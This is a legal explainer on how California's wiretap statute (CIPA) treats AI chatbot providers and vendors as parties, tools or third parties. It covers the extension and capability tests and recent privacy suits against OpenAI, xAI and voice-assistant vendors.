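# When an AI provider is a third party to its users' conversations

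## The people in an assistant conversation and the wiretap rules

When a person talks to an AI assistant, at least one company, and often more, processes the words. Wiretap law can treat such a company as the other party to the conversation, as a tool of one of the parties, or as a third party, an outsider who listens in. Most American cases that depend on this classification arise under the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 (CIPA). The legislators who passed it had telephone taps in mind, as the lawyers Loring, Ramsden and Lee (2026) point out in *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand*, but plaintiffs now use it against chatbots on ordinary websites. The lawyers report that plaintiffs filed more chatbot wiretap cases in 2025 than in the previous several years combined.

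A customer uses the chat window on a shoe shop's website to ask whether the shop will take back boots worn once. In this example, the customer is the **user** and the shop is the **deployer**, the business that offers an assistant to its customers, staff or callers. The shop probably did not build the language model behind the window. The question goes to another company, the **provider**, which runs the model and sends back a reply under the shop's name. There may be other companies between the shop and the provider, such as a seller of chat software that itself rents a model. Any outside company whose software a deployer uses to handle conversations is a **vendor**, and a provider is one kind of vendor.

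As far as the customer can tell, the only participants are the customer and the shop. Loring and colleagues describe the legal position similarly. The shop is a party to the conversation, but the vendor whose software processes it in real time may not be.

### Why it matters who is a party

Under California's party exception, a party to a conversation may listen to it without the permission an outsider would need. The rule comes from a dispute over a meeting room in San Jose.

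In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the California Court of Appeal held that a participant who secretly records a phone call does not violate section 631 of the Penal Code, CIPA's wiretapping provision. In early 1973 Robert Ulrich, a city's public information officer, called Harold Rogers, a city council candidate, to say that Rogers's taxpayers' group did not seem to qualify for free use of the council chambers. Rogers grew angry, and Ulrich began recording the call without telling him. Ulrich later played part of the tape to the vice mayor, and Rogers sued. The court reasoned that a participant's recorder transcribes the message as it arrives rather than intercepting it on its way. It also cited a dictionary definition of "eavesdrop" as listening secretly, and concluded that "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation."

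The text of section 631 contains no party exception. The court inferred one from CIPA's preamble, section 630, in which the Legislature declared that eavesdropping devices threatened personal liberty. Another Court of Appeal panel applied the exception in *Warden v. Kahn* (1979), and the California Supreme Court, in *Ribas v. Clark*, likewise described the target of section 631 as the secret monitoring of conversations by third parties.

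That reasoning depends on secrecy, and it fits the shop much better than the provider. The customer knows that the shop is reading the question about the boots but may never have heard of the company that runs the model. The provider usually replies that its software is only the shop's tool, no more a listener than Ulrich's tape recorder was. To judge that argument, some California courts consider whether the vendor uses the conversation for its own purposes (the extension test), while others consider whether it is able to (the capability test).

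The permission an outsider needs also varies from place to place. Under one-party consent, the rule in federal law and most states, one participant's agreement makes a recording or interception lawful. Under all-party consent, every participant must agree, so the shop cannot consent to a listener on the customer's behalf. *Explaining all-party consent* (Rijo, 2026) finds this rule in the statutes of about a dozen states, including California.

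### Section 631(a), clause by clause

Subdivision (a) of California Penal Code section 631 states its prohibitions and their penalties in a single sentence of more than two hundred words. The court in Warden called the section "quite ambiguous." The prohibitions can be divided into four clauses, and a user's lawyer has to show that the facts fit at least one.

The first clause forbids anyone to tap, or make any unauthorized connection with, a "telegraph or telephone wire, line, cable, or instrument." This describes the classic wiretap and is hard to apply to a chat window. In Gutierrez v. Converse, a case close to the boot example, a customer sued the shoe retailer Converse over a website chat that ran on a vendor's software. In July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal courts in California and other western states, ruled for Converse. According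 to the law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*, one of the court's reasons was that the plaintiff had no evidence of an unauthorized connection to a telephone line or instrument.

The second clause, which concerns the message, matters most in chatbot cases. It applies to anyone who willfully reads a communication, or tries to read it or learn its contents or meaning, without the consent of all parties or in some other unauthorized manner. The reading or attempt must happen while the message is in transit, or is being sent from or received at a place in California. A plaintiff therefore has to show a willful act, a lack of consent, and that the timing and contents requirements are met. Defendants regularly dispute the last two.

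"Contents" here means the substance of a communication as opposed to facts about it. Mayer Brown's *The Ninth Circuit Briefly Speaks on CIPA Section 631* (2025) defines contents as any information concerning the "substance, purport, or meaning" of the communication. Website owners have had some success arguing that clicks and mouse movements are records of a visit rather than contents. That argument does little to help a chatbot's deployer, since a typed question about a return is plainly a message with a meaning.

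The third clause forbids anyone to use, or to communicate to others, information "so obtained." The leading case is the California Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Tavernetti v. Superior Court*. Joseph Maco, a telephone company lineman, cut in on a line he was testing and heard a man offer 100,000 pills for sale. Later he heard the same voice offering a million. He told the police in Escondido, who obtained a search warrant based on his account and found drugs. Section 631 exempts telephone companies and their employees when they act to maintain or operate the service, and the trial court had accepted that Maco was doing so when he cut in. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse his telling the police what he heard. It read the section as covering three independent kinds of conduct (tapping, trying to learn the contents, and using or passing on information obtained by either) and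 ruled that passing on an intercepted conversation is illegal even if the interception was lawful. The evidence was therefore inadmissible.

Two of the seven justices dissented. Justice Clark objected that a person who innocently overhears a crime in the making could now do nothing lawful to prevent it. That objection has some force for AI providers, whose staff may come across dangerous messages during routine work. If the provider is an outsider to the conversation, its staff are in roughly Maco's position but have less protection, because the exemption names public utilities and telephone companies but not software companies.

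The fourth clause brings the shop into the case because it covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" another person to do any of these things.

Section 631 is a criminal statute. A first offense carries a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment, or both, and the maximum fine for a repeat offender is $10,000. But the chatbot disputes are civil suits.

### Recording: sections 632 and 632.7

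The party exception belongs to section 631, and a deployer that relies on it can still break two neighboring provisions.

Section 632 of the California Penal Code forbids the use of an electronic amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop on or record a "confidential communication" without the consent of all parties. It also bans secret recording by the participants themselves. In *Forest E. Olson, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1976), the court rejected a defense argument that participants were exempt. The defense relied on the section's exclusion for individuals whom all parties know to be overhearing or recording, and argued that everyone on a call knows the other participants can hear. Under the court's reading, Ulrich might have been liable under section 632 for using his tape recorder if Rogers had pleaded the section in time, although the *Rogers* court doubted that a call to a public employee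 about public business could be confidential.

Section 632 covers only confidential communications. A communication is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it confined to the parties, unless the parties may reasonably expect somebody to overhear or record it. The shop has a decent argument that a customer typing into a chat window expects a record to exist, since the whole exchange appears on the screen. The argument is weaker if the customer is describing symptoms to a clinic.

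Section 632.7 dates from 1992, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*. It drops the confidentiality requirement and applies instead to particular equipment. In FindLaw's text, the section covers anyone who, without the consent of all parties, intercepts or receives a communication and intentionally records it, or assists in doing so. The communication must be between a cellular or cordless phone and another cellular, cordless or landline phone. "Communication" includes voice, data and images.

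In 2021, the California Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc.* that section 632.7 applies to parties to a call as well as nonparties. This had been unclear for years, and the decision reversed a Court of Appeal ruling that had limited the section to nonparties. If the owner of the boots calls the shop from a mobile phone, an AI voice agent answers on a landline, and the shop records the call without the customer's consent, the shop cannot rely on the party exception. It also does not matter whether the conversation about the boots is confidential. A customer who types the same question on a laptop is not using any of the pairs of phones listed in section 632.7, so on its face the section does not apply.

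### What a successful user can recover

Section 637.2 lets any person injured by one of these crimes sue "the person who committed the violation" for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, and also seek an injunction. The plaintiff need not have suffered any actual damages. Tripled damages exceed $5,000 only when the loss is more than about $1,667, and a question about boots seems unlikely to cause a loss that large. In practice, the relevant figure is therefore $5,000 per violation, though the parties may still dispute how many violations the defendant committed or whether the user validly consented.

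California amended the section on September 30, 2026, and some commentary from earlier in the year is now misleading. In April, Loring and colleagues described the pending bill, SB 690, as exempting interceptions for a "commercial business purpose." The enacted version is much narrower, as GovBuddy's copy of *SB 690* (2026) shows. It keeps the $5,000 remedy but bars private plaintiffs from suing private actors over conduct on websites and apps under section 638.51, which restricts devices known as pen registers and trap and trace devices. Only the Attorney General may bring those suits. The law firm ZwillGen, in *SB 690 Passes California Legislature* (2026), expected the change to take effect on January 1, 2027. It also noted that the bill does not amend section 631. Users can therefore still bring chatbot claims under that section.

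### Suing the shop for what its vendor did

The customer with the boots could sue the provider under section 631 if it read the message as an outsider. The customer could also sue the shop, which cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation but can help someone else do so. The shop is often the more convenient target because its name is on the website. But the shop can be liable for aiding only if the provider eavesdropped. If the provider is merely the shop's tool, or never read anything in transit, that claim fails. Some courts also require a guilty state of mind. Mayer Brown quotes a federal district court in California that required at least knowledge of the conduct that will violate the statute and a purpose of aiding it.

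Two short Ninth Circuit rulings from June 2025 show how much a case can depend on whether the plaintiff pleads this theory. Both concerned session replay software, which records a website visitor's clicks, typing and scrolling for later playback.

In *Thomas v. Papa John's International, Inc.*, decided on June 18, 2025, Dacia Thomas had ordered from the pizza chain's website, which used software from a company called FullStory. The law firm Crowell's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping* (2025) reports her allegation that the software captured visitors' data in real time and linked each visitor to visits on other sites that used FullStory's code. But her claim under section 631 was that Papa John's itself had eavesdropped. Citing Rogers, the three judges held that a party cannot be liable under section 631 for "eavesdropping" on its own conversation.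 They added that Thomas had not alleged that Papa John's aided anyone else, and affirmed the dismissal. They rejected Papa John's argument that California was the wrong place to sue it, holding that courts there can hear a suit against the owner of a website that has a national audience, profits from Californians and collects their information.

Two days later the same three judges decided *Mikulsky v. Bloomingdale's, LLC* (2025). Erica Mikulsky had sued the department store over similar software, but she alleged that Bloomingdale's had aided or employed the session replay companies to read her communications. The judges revived her claim. They also disagreed with the district court by finding that she had alleged real-time capture of the contents of her communications, not just their characteristics.

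Crowell seems too optimistic in telling its clients that Thomas lets businesses with embedded software or chatbots "breathe a little easier." The court did not decide whether FullStory was a third party, and Mikulsky shows how a plaintiff can plead around Thomas. The ruling therefore gives little reassurance to a shop sued for aiding its chatbot provider. Both rulings are also unpublished memoranda, which the Ninth Circuit does not treat as precedent outside narrow exceptions.

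A plaintiff who pleads the theory well still needs evidence to support it. Gutierrez, decided less than three weeks after Mikulsky, had reached summary judgment. Maatman, Donoho and Garippo, in *Ninth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment For Defendant On CIPA Claim*, report that the plaintiff had no evidence from which a reasonable jury could conclude that Converse had helped its vendor read, or try to read, her chat messages in real time. Fisher Phillips adds that the vendor's possible access to the messages was not enough.

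A suit can also fail early if the complaint does not establish who was talking to whom. In Karwowski v. Gen Digital, the plaintiffs claimed under CIPA and the federal wiretap statute that the owner of a browser extension had intercepted users' exchanges with search engines. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in October 2025 because the plaintiffs had failed to allege that the company was not a party to those communications (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception*, 2025).

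## Finding out whom the user is talking to

The plaintiffs in Karwowski lost because they never established that the owner of the browser extension was a third party to the conversation. Whether an AI provider is a third party depends on how a business has deployed the model. The same model can answer people in the provider's own app, write replies under a shoe shop's name, and summarize a phone call between two people who have never heard of the provider.

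### Ways of deploying a model

The simplest case is the provider's own chatbot. When someone writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI's model replies. There is no deployer, so the user is talking to OpenAI, the provider.

The shop in the boot example puts the model behind its own chat window. Its software sends the customer's question to the provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's program send requests to another's. The software usually adds instructions, such as the shop's returns policy, and then displays the model's reply. The customer is talking to the shop, since the window carries the shop's name and the answer commits the shop to accepting or refusing the boots. But the comparison with Ulrich's tape recorder is weaker than providers suggest, because the recorder never replied to Rogers, whereas the provider's model writes the replies the customer reads.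 A provider could cite this as evidence that it takes part in the conversation, but a plaintiff could use it to argue that the provider is too active to be a mere tool.

Duane Morris' *California Court Allows Privacy Claims Against AI Voice Assistant* describes a similar arrangement for restaurant phone calls. ConverseNow supplies a voice assistant that restaurants, including Domino's, use to answer calls and take orders. In Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, a customer alleges that her call to order a pizza ran through ConverseNow's servers, which recorded her name, address and credit card details without her knowledge. She meant to talk to Domino's, but perhaps nobody there heard the call. ConverseNow could be seen as the restaurant's receptionist or as a stranger who answered the restaurant's phone.

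Call analysis software processes conversations between two people. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a suit against Invoca, whose software allegedly records consumers' support calls to a business and feeds them to an AI algorithm. The business receives dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts. Neither the caller nor the employee talks to the software, so Invoca can hardly claim to be a party in its own right. Its natural defense is that it works as an extension of the business.

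A meeting notetaker also transcribes a conversation between people, but usually one of them chose to use it. Otter's notetaker can join a video call as a visible attendee, while Granola's works from the sound on one participant's computer, so the others may see no sign of it. The person who chose the notetaker is the provider's customer and has accepted its terms, but the other participants may not have accepted any.

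An assistant built into mail or chat, such as Google's Gemini, works on messages between correspondents. Google already carries and stores a Gmail user's mail, so the assistant brings no new company into the exchange, but it changes how Google uses those messages. A person who writes to a Gmail user from another mail service is talking to that user, and had no say in whether the user turned the assistant on.

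A conversation can also pass through several companies. The shop may rent its chat window from a chatbot vendor, which sends the customer's words on to a model provider. Phone calls can work the same way. In Lisota v. Heartland Dental, a patient's dentist had allegedly hired Heartland to take overflow calls, and Heartland had hired RingCentral for its AI-based phone service. A lawyer has to classify each company separately, because one may only pass the words on while the next stores them. A provider makes its contractual promises to whoever signed the contract. If that was the chatbot vendor, the shop may never have read them.

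### The facts to establish

A product's name rarely shows whom the user is talking to, and courts expect plaintiffs to be specific. In Thele v. Google, a suit over Gemini's access to users' mail, chats and video calls, a judge dismissed the complaint with permission to amend, partly because the users had not said clearly enough what data Google accessed (Law360, *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*).

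A lawyer classifying a provider can begin with who answers the customer first. If the model replies, the customer is talking to the provider's machine. If a shop employee replies and the model only suggests wording, the provider is overhearing a conversation between two people. Many chat windows start with the model and hand difficult customers to a person, so who the customer is talking to can change partway through. The lawyer then needs to know whether the provider still receives messages after the handover.

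It also matters whose servers receive the customer's message, and in what order. A chat window is often a vendor's code running inside the shop's web page, and that code can send the message directly from the browser to the vendor before the shop receives anything. In other setups, the shop's own server receives the message and forwards it. The shop can then argue that the message was no longer in transit when the provider read it, because it had already arrived. Anyone can check part of this route with a web browser's developer tools, which list the servers a page contacts. Those tools cannot show what the shop's server does next, so the customer cannot see a provider that receives messages only from that server.

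The lawyer should also ask when the model processes the words. A model that answers a question has to process it immediately, but software that scores phone calls can work live or wait until the caller hangs up. A provider may process the same words more than once. In a typical chat built on an API, the shop's software sends the earlier messages again with each new one, because the model keeps no memory between requests. An automated check for misuse may run even later.

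Under a zero data retention term, the provider does not store conversations after answering, but its model must still process the customer's words. If the provider keeps logs, the lawyer needs to know whether they contain the full text or only facts such as the time and length of a message, and when the provider deletes the logs.

The next step is to find out which employees and outside contractors can read the logs. A provider's rules may let only a small safety team open conversations, while many engineers hold credentials that would let them do the same. This difference between permission and ability is likely to matter most in a court that applies the capability test.

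Finally, the contract may forbid the provider from using the conversations to train models or improve its products, or from combining them with other deployers' data. The lawyer cannot assume that the contract forbids a use it does not mention. A privacy setting that the provider can change on its own protects the deployer less than a promise the deployer can enforce in court.

An outsider can test who answers and trace part of the route a user's words take. Most of the other evidence is in contracts, system settings and employees' memories. Plaintiffs therefore plead much of this on "information and belief," meaning they think it is true but do not know it firsthand.

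### A shoe shop to work with

The example of the customer with the boots needs more detail about the shop's practices. The hypothetical shop described below takes ordinary care, and later sections return to it.

| Fact | The shoe shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| Who answers first | The provider's model, under the shop's name |
| Whose servers receive the words | The shop's server, which forwards them to the provider through an API |
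| When the model processes them | Within seconds of the customer pressing "send" |
| What the provider logs | Messages and replies, for 30 days |
| Who reads the logs | The provider's staff, who read a small sample to check for misuse |
| What the contract forbids | Training models on the conversations |
| How many people use it | 10,000 Californians a year |

The customer here is clearly talking to the shop, but it is less clear whether the provider is the shop's tool or a third party. The provider resembles a tool because it responds only when the shop's software calls it and is not allowed to train on what it learns. But its staff read some of the messages, and reading a question about returns a week later does not improve the answer the customer received. The shop can argue that these checks are part of the service it bought, while a plaintiff can argue that the provider runs them to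 protect itself.

Small changes to the facts would alter the case. Without the 30-day logs, the staff would have nothing to sample, though the model would still process each message live. If the shop's employees wrote the replies and the model only summarized each chat for their manager, the provider would look much more like Invoca. And if the contract allowed training, the plaintiff could point to a use of the conversations that plainly benefits the provider.

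### The provider's own chatbot

A person who opens ChatGPT or Grok sends messages to the provider itself, with no shop involved, which gives the provider a strong claim to the party exception. A user's objection that a program cannot be a party does little to weaken that claim, because the message still goes to the provider's servers, as the user intends, just as a letter reaches a company even if a machine opens the envelope.

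Several plaintiffs have therefore looked for someone else who received the words. Amargo Couture, a San Diego resident, sued OpenAI on May 13, 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of California. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), her lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, accuse OpenAI of helping Meta and Google eavesdrop on ChatGPT users by building their tracking code into the ChatGPT website, rather than of eavesdropping itself. OpenAI is in the same position as Bloomingdale's in Mikulsky, as a party that allegedly let outsiders listen.

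Couture sues under sections 631 and 632, as well as the federal wiretap statute and California's constitution and common law. She wants to represent everyone whose identifying information and ChatGPT conversations reached outsiders through the website, a group her lawyers estimate to be in the millions.

Her account of the mechanism begins with the Facebook Pixel, code that Meta offers to advertisers for their websites. As a browser loads a page that contains the Pixel, Meta's code makes it send a separate message to Meta's servers. On ChatGPT's site, Couture alleges, that message contained the topic of the user's query and cookies, small files that identify a browser or its user. One cookie holds the Facebook ID of anyone logged in to Facebook, and anybody who has the ID can look up the person's profile and name. Couture says she routinely used Facebook in the same browser.

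The complaint is less clear about how much of a conversation left the site. In places Couture alleges that OpenAI disclosed what users entered, but her headings refer to "query topics," and her main example is the title of a browser tab. If a user asks who won the Super Bowl in 2005, the question allegedly becomes the title, and Meta receives it. A title can hold all of a short question like that, but it could reveal only the subject of a page-long account of an illness, as "Chemotherapy side effects" would. Such a title probably counts as "contents" under section 631. Still, disclosing titles would be much narrower than disclosing whole conversations, and the Super Bowl example does not show that OpenAI disclosed whole conversations.

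Google allegedly received information about queries too, along with a cookie containing the user's Google profile ID. Couture also alleges that when someone created an account or logged in with an email address, Google received a "hashed" version of the address, a string of characters computed from it. Google can run the same computation on every address it already knows and look for a match, so the hash identifies a person with a Google account almost as well as the address would. Her lawyers write that Google can "decrypt" the hash, which is not quite right because no key turns a hash back into the address.

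Couture also alleges that Meta and Google add what they receive to the data they use to target advertisements. She needs this allegation in courts that apply the extension test. A company that feeds users' questions into its own advertising business would be a third party under either test.

Similar suits preceded Couture's. On March 31, plaintiffs accused the AI search company Perplexity of giving Meta and Google full access to users' conversations through trackers that load when users log in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). Saje Lim, a Californian, sued OpenAI on May 5 over the same two trackers that Couture later named. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) called Lim's complaint one of the first in federal court over the disclosure of what users tell chatbots. Lim dropped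 the case on May 13, the day Couture filed hers, according to *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*, from p4sc4l's newsletter. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Lim can sue again, and it did not settle whether the allegations are true.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss Couture's suit on July 16, 2026. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that OpenAI argued she had consented to the alleged disclosures by accepting its privacy policy. It cited policy language under which users' prompts go to vendors and service providers, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026).

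Couture rewrote her complaint before Judge Marilyn Huff had ruled. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) reports that the new version quotes OpenAI's publications. In one from January, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day. In another, from June, it says 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. Couture alleges that OpenAI encourages people to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise save for a doctor or a close friend. Although these figures do not show that any health question reached Meta, they are more useful as evidence of what users expected, because a company that invites people to confide medical information will find it harder to argue that they should have foreseen advertising trackers.

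OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended complaint on August 19. It argued that Couture was presenting ubiquitous analytics and marketing technology as eavesdropping tools, and that she had consented to the data practices disclosed in the terms of ChatGPT, Facebook and Google, all of which she used (MLex, *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping*, 2026). According to Shopifreaks, OpenAI also said that its policy makes no exception for prompts about health or budgeting. The motion was pending in late August, and Judge Huff had tentatively set a hearing for November 2.

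OpenAI can make these arguments without either denying or admitting that data went to Meta and Google. At this stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so a defendant gains little by disputing them.

A weak point in the consent argument is the phrase "vendors and service providers," which a reader would probably take to mean companies that work for OpenAI, such as one that hosts its servers or counts its visitors. If Meta and Google did only that kind of work, the phrase covers them, and under the extension test they may not be third parties at all. If they also used the queries to sell advertising, as Couture alleges, it is much less clear that a user who accepted the policy agreed to that use. It matters little that many websites use the same trackers, because people tell ChatGPT things they tell few other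 websites.

### The suit over Grok

Austin Skaggs sued xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in federal court in California on May 14, 2026, a day after Couture's filing (Top Class Actions, 2026). Skaggs alleges that xAI shared users' conversations with outside companies without the users' consent. According to Kim (2026), in *Grok Chatbot Shares Private Info With Tech Cos., Suit Says*, the alleged recipients are Meta, Google and TikTok, and their alleged purpose is advertising. Like Couture, Skaggs relies on the federal wiretap statute and CIPA. He wants to represent everyone whose identifying information and Grok conversations reached outsiders through the site, according to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok*.

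Skaggs also makes a broader allegation than the one about tab titles: that trackers on Grok's website passed along each query, together with the page's unique web address, title and other metadata, even for users who had opted out of cookies (Shopifreaks' *xAI faces a class action*, 2026). If Skaggs can prove that this happened to users who had opted out, xAI will have trouble arguing that at least those users consented, because a general privacy policy is poor evidence that people agreed to something they had specifically refused.

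xAI has already had difficulty holding users to its terms. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to send a Grok user's proposed privacy class action to Texas, where xAI's terms require users to sue. The judge found that Grok's platform, including its sign-up and chat screens, does not give reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports. The ruling concerned where the case belongs and decided nothing about wiretapping. But if users did not have fair notice of the terms, xAI will also struggle to use those terms as proof that they agreed to share their conversations. The ruling helps Couture less, because it depends on the design of Grok's screens, and OpenAI says that she accepted its policy when she created her account.

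*AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes an early ruling against Otter as offering both clues and complications for the ChatGPT and Grok cases. The comparison with Otter fits the advertising companies, Meta and Google, better than it fits the providers. Otter's notetaker listens to people who are talking to each other, whereas ChatGPT's users write to OpenAI on purpose. Users who tell ChatGPT about an illness aren't trying to tell Meta or Google.

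### Contractors who read the chats

In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

A wiretap theory would fit these facts badly. A contractor who opens a stored chat days after the user wrote it is probably not reading it in transit. A contractor who reads it only to do a job for OpenAI also looks like OpenAI's tool under the extension test, much as a temporary worker in the shoe shop's mailroom is not an eavesdropper on the shop's mail. The capability test is stricter, since a contractor's firm may be able to use what its staff see, whatever its contract says. A claim that OpenAI misled its users avoids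 these difficulties because it depends on what the company told people about their privacy, and the party exception is no defense to it. The same is true of complaints about what a provider itself does with the words, such as an October 2026 suit over training on children's chats, described in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

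## The extension test and the capability test

The extension test and the capability test come from federal trial judges in California, not from the text of section 631. The judges devised them while deciding how to apply two older cases about telephone calls to website software. In one case a man recorded his own call, and in the other a woman asked a friend to listen in on hers.

### The recorder and the friend

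In *Rogers v. Ulrich*, Ulrich controlled the recorder throughout. The telephone company had put a recorder jack on his phone, and he used it to tape calls with city officials and passed excerpts to local radio stations. He plugged in the recorder when Rogers began to threaten his job, and nobody else heard the call until he chose to play the tape. The California Court of Appeal held that a participant who records a call this way is not eavesdropping. The court did not have to consider a recorder that belonged to another company and left a copy of every tape with its maker.

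In the Supreme Court of California's *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the listener was a person, Joan Clark. According to the complaint, Richard Ribas's former wife had consulted a lawyer about the tax consequences of their divorce settlement, and Ribas had quarreled with the lawyer by telephone. About an hour later, she went to Clark's place of business, called Ribas, and asked Clark to listen on an extension telephone. At his former wife's prompting, Ribas described his talk with the lawyer. Clark later testified at an arbitration hearing that she had heard him admit to keeping his wife from getting a lawyer during the divorce, and Ribas sued Clark.

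The court let his section 631 claim proceed. It reasoned that anyone who confides in another person risks having the words repeated, but that letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear them as the speaker says them is different. Secret listening deprives speakers of control over who hears them firsthand. The court added that the auditor could be "a person or mechanical device."

Clark seems to have had no purpose of her own. She listened because a friend asked her to, and the court did not inquire into her motives. The court also thought the Legislature probably wanted to stop people from evading section 632's recording ban by having a secretary secretly transcribe a call over an extension. A secretary who did that would be working only for the employer.

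The court cannot have meant every mechanical device, because it endorsed Rogers in a footnote of the same opinion. Later judges therefore had to decide whether a company whose software captures a website visitor's words is more like Ulrich's recorder or more like Clark.

### The vendor as a tape recorder

Noom, which sells a weight-loss app, placed FullStory's session replay code on its website, which let it watch a visit live or play it back later. The recordings stayed on FullStory's servers. Audra Graham and Stacy Moise, who had looked at Noom's diet plans, sued both companies. They alleged that the software captured visitors' height, weight, exercise habits and some medical information, even if the visitor never finished the form.

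The extension test comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which Judge Beeler of the federal district court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims. The plaintiffs had alleged that FullStory captured and stored the data and let Noom analyze it, but not that FullStory used the data itself. Judge Beeler therefore considered FullStory "an extension of Noom" that supplied a tool like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. Because FullStory had not eavesdropped, Noom had not aided any eavesdropping.

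The judge contrasted FullStory with two companies that had failed to win the same protection. Under the extension test, the decisive difference was what each company did with the recordings. Facebook had used its plug-ins to follow its users around other companies' websites, even when they were not signed in, and sold what it learned to advertisers. NaviStone, a data broker, had put code on the website of the outdoor retailer Moosejaw. The code recorded keystrokes, clicks and scrolling, much as FullStory's did, but NaviStone then worked out who the anonymous visitors were and built marketing databases about them.

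The Moosejaw ruling fits that explanation only partly. NaviStone argued that it was a party because the visitor's browser sent signals to it directly. Judge Chhabria answered that a person who presses against a door to listen is still an eavesdropper, even though the sound waves reach his ears directly. On that reasoning, the listener does wrong by listening, whether or not he later sells what he heard.

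The extension test has a sensible rationale. If Noom had written the replay software itself, the plaintiffs would have had no claim against it under section 631, and it seems odd that renting the same software should be a crime. But renting changes who holds the recordings. The company that made Ulrich's recorder never had his tape, whereas FullStory had every recording on its own servers.

Graham also does not protect every company that calls itself a service provider. When the e-commerce company Shopify relied on the case, the court pointed out that even Graham depended on whether the defendant used the data for its own benefit, according to the National Law Review.

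### The vendor as a possible listener

In January 2019 Florentino Javier filled in an online form to get a life insurance quote from Assurance IQ. The form asked about his medical history and ran TrustedForm, a product of the software company ActiveProspect. TrustedForm records visits to web forms so that a business accused of unlawful telemarketing can show that the consumer agreed to its calls. ActiveProspect stores the recordings on its servers. Javier learned about his recording in April 2020, when his lawyer sent a letter alleging telemarketing violations and received a video replay of the visit in response.

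In a 2022 ruling on consent, the Ninth Circuit left open whether ActiveProspect was a third party. Judge Charles Breyer of the Northern District of California took up that question in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* in January 2023 and rejected the extension test for two reasons.

Judge Breyer relied partly on the text of section 631(a). The second clause, which covers reading messages in transit, does not require the reader to do anything with the message afterwards. The third clause covers use. He concluded that a court that excuses vendors who make no use of a conversation adds the third clause's use requirement to the second. This makes the third clause largely redundant, because anyone who violated the second clause would then also violate the third.

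His other reason was Ribas, in which the state's highest court had not considered Clark's intentions or how she used what she heard. The injury was that someone was listening without Ribas's knowledge.

Judge Breyer explained that Ulrich's tape recorder was lawful because a tape recorder has no independent ability to divulge a recording for any purpose but its owner's. Under this capability test, a vendor is a third party if it has that ability and a tool if it does not. Javier had alleged that ActiveProspect monitored, analyzed and stored visits to Assurance's website and could use the information for other purposes. He did not need to allege that ActiveProspect had ever used it that way.

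The defendants objected that websites would have to disclose every such tool or build their own. Judge Breyer replied that websites routinely ask visitors for consent, such as for cookies. He wrote that "it has always mattered who is holding the tape recorder," and agreed that Javier would have had no claim if Assurance had written TrustedForm itself.

Javier still lost, because he sued too late. CIPA gives plaintiffs one year to sue, he had waited about fifteen months, and the judge found that he should have suspected something sooner. The outcome therefore did not depend on the passage that made the order famous. Even if it had, other trial judges would have been free to disagree, since one federal trial judge's ruling does not bind another.

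### How good the textual argument is

Judge Breyer's reading is persuasive if the extension test makes use an element of the crime, but less persuasive as a criticism of Judge Beeler's decision in Graham. She looked at FullStory's use of the data to decide whether FullStory was separate from Noom, a question about the party exception. A stranger who taps a phone line is liable under the second clause even if he never uses what he hears. Only a vendor working for one of the parties benefits from not using the conversation, so the third clause is not redundant.

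If a use requirement adds to the text of the second clause, so does a capability requirement, because the words "capability to use" do not appear there either. Read as literally as Judge Breyer's argument suggests, the clause would cover any vendor that read a message in transit without everyone's consent, whatever it could do with the message later. The capability test is a compromise between that reading and Rogers.

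His argument from Ribas is stronger. Clark listened for her friend's benefit, so a rule that excuses anyone who acts only for a party would seem to excuse her too. A defender of the extension test can answer that Clark understood the call, remembered it and later testified about it, whereas perhaps nobody at FullStory ever watched a recording. This reply is fair for a company that stores recordings. It is weaker for an AI provider, because the provider's model has to work out what the customer means before it can answer, and it fails for any messages that the provider's staff read.

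In *Jones v. Peloton Interactive* (2024), Judge Lorenz of the federal trial court in San Diego took a middle position. He acknowledged the warning in *Javier* but considered both how a vendor gathers and handles data and how it uses them, because he thought the two were often intertwined. That seems closer to how plaintiffs present evidence in practice, since a plaintiff who describes where a vendor sends a chat after receiving it is usually also describing what the vendor wants it for.

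### Same software, different answers

The two approaches have produced opposite rulings about the same companies' software.

| Vendor and product | Court found only a tool | Court found a possible third party |
|---|---|---|
| FullStory, session replay | Graham v. Noom, 2021 | Saleh v. Nike, 2021 |
| ActiveProspect, recording of web forms | Williams v. What If Holdings, December 2022 | Javier v. Assurance IQ, January 2023 |
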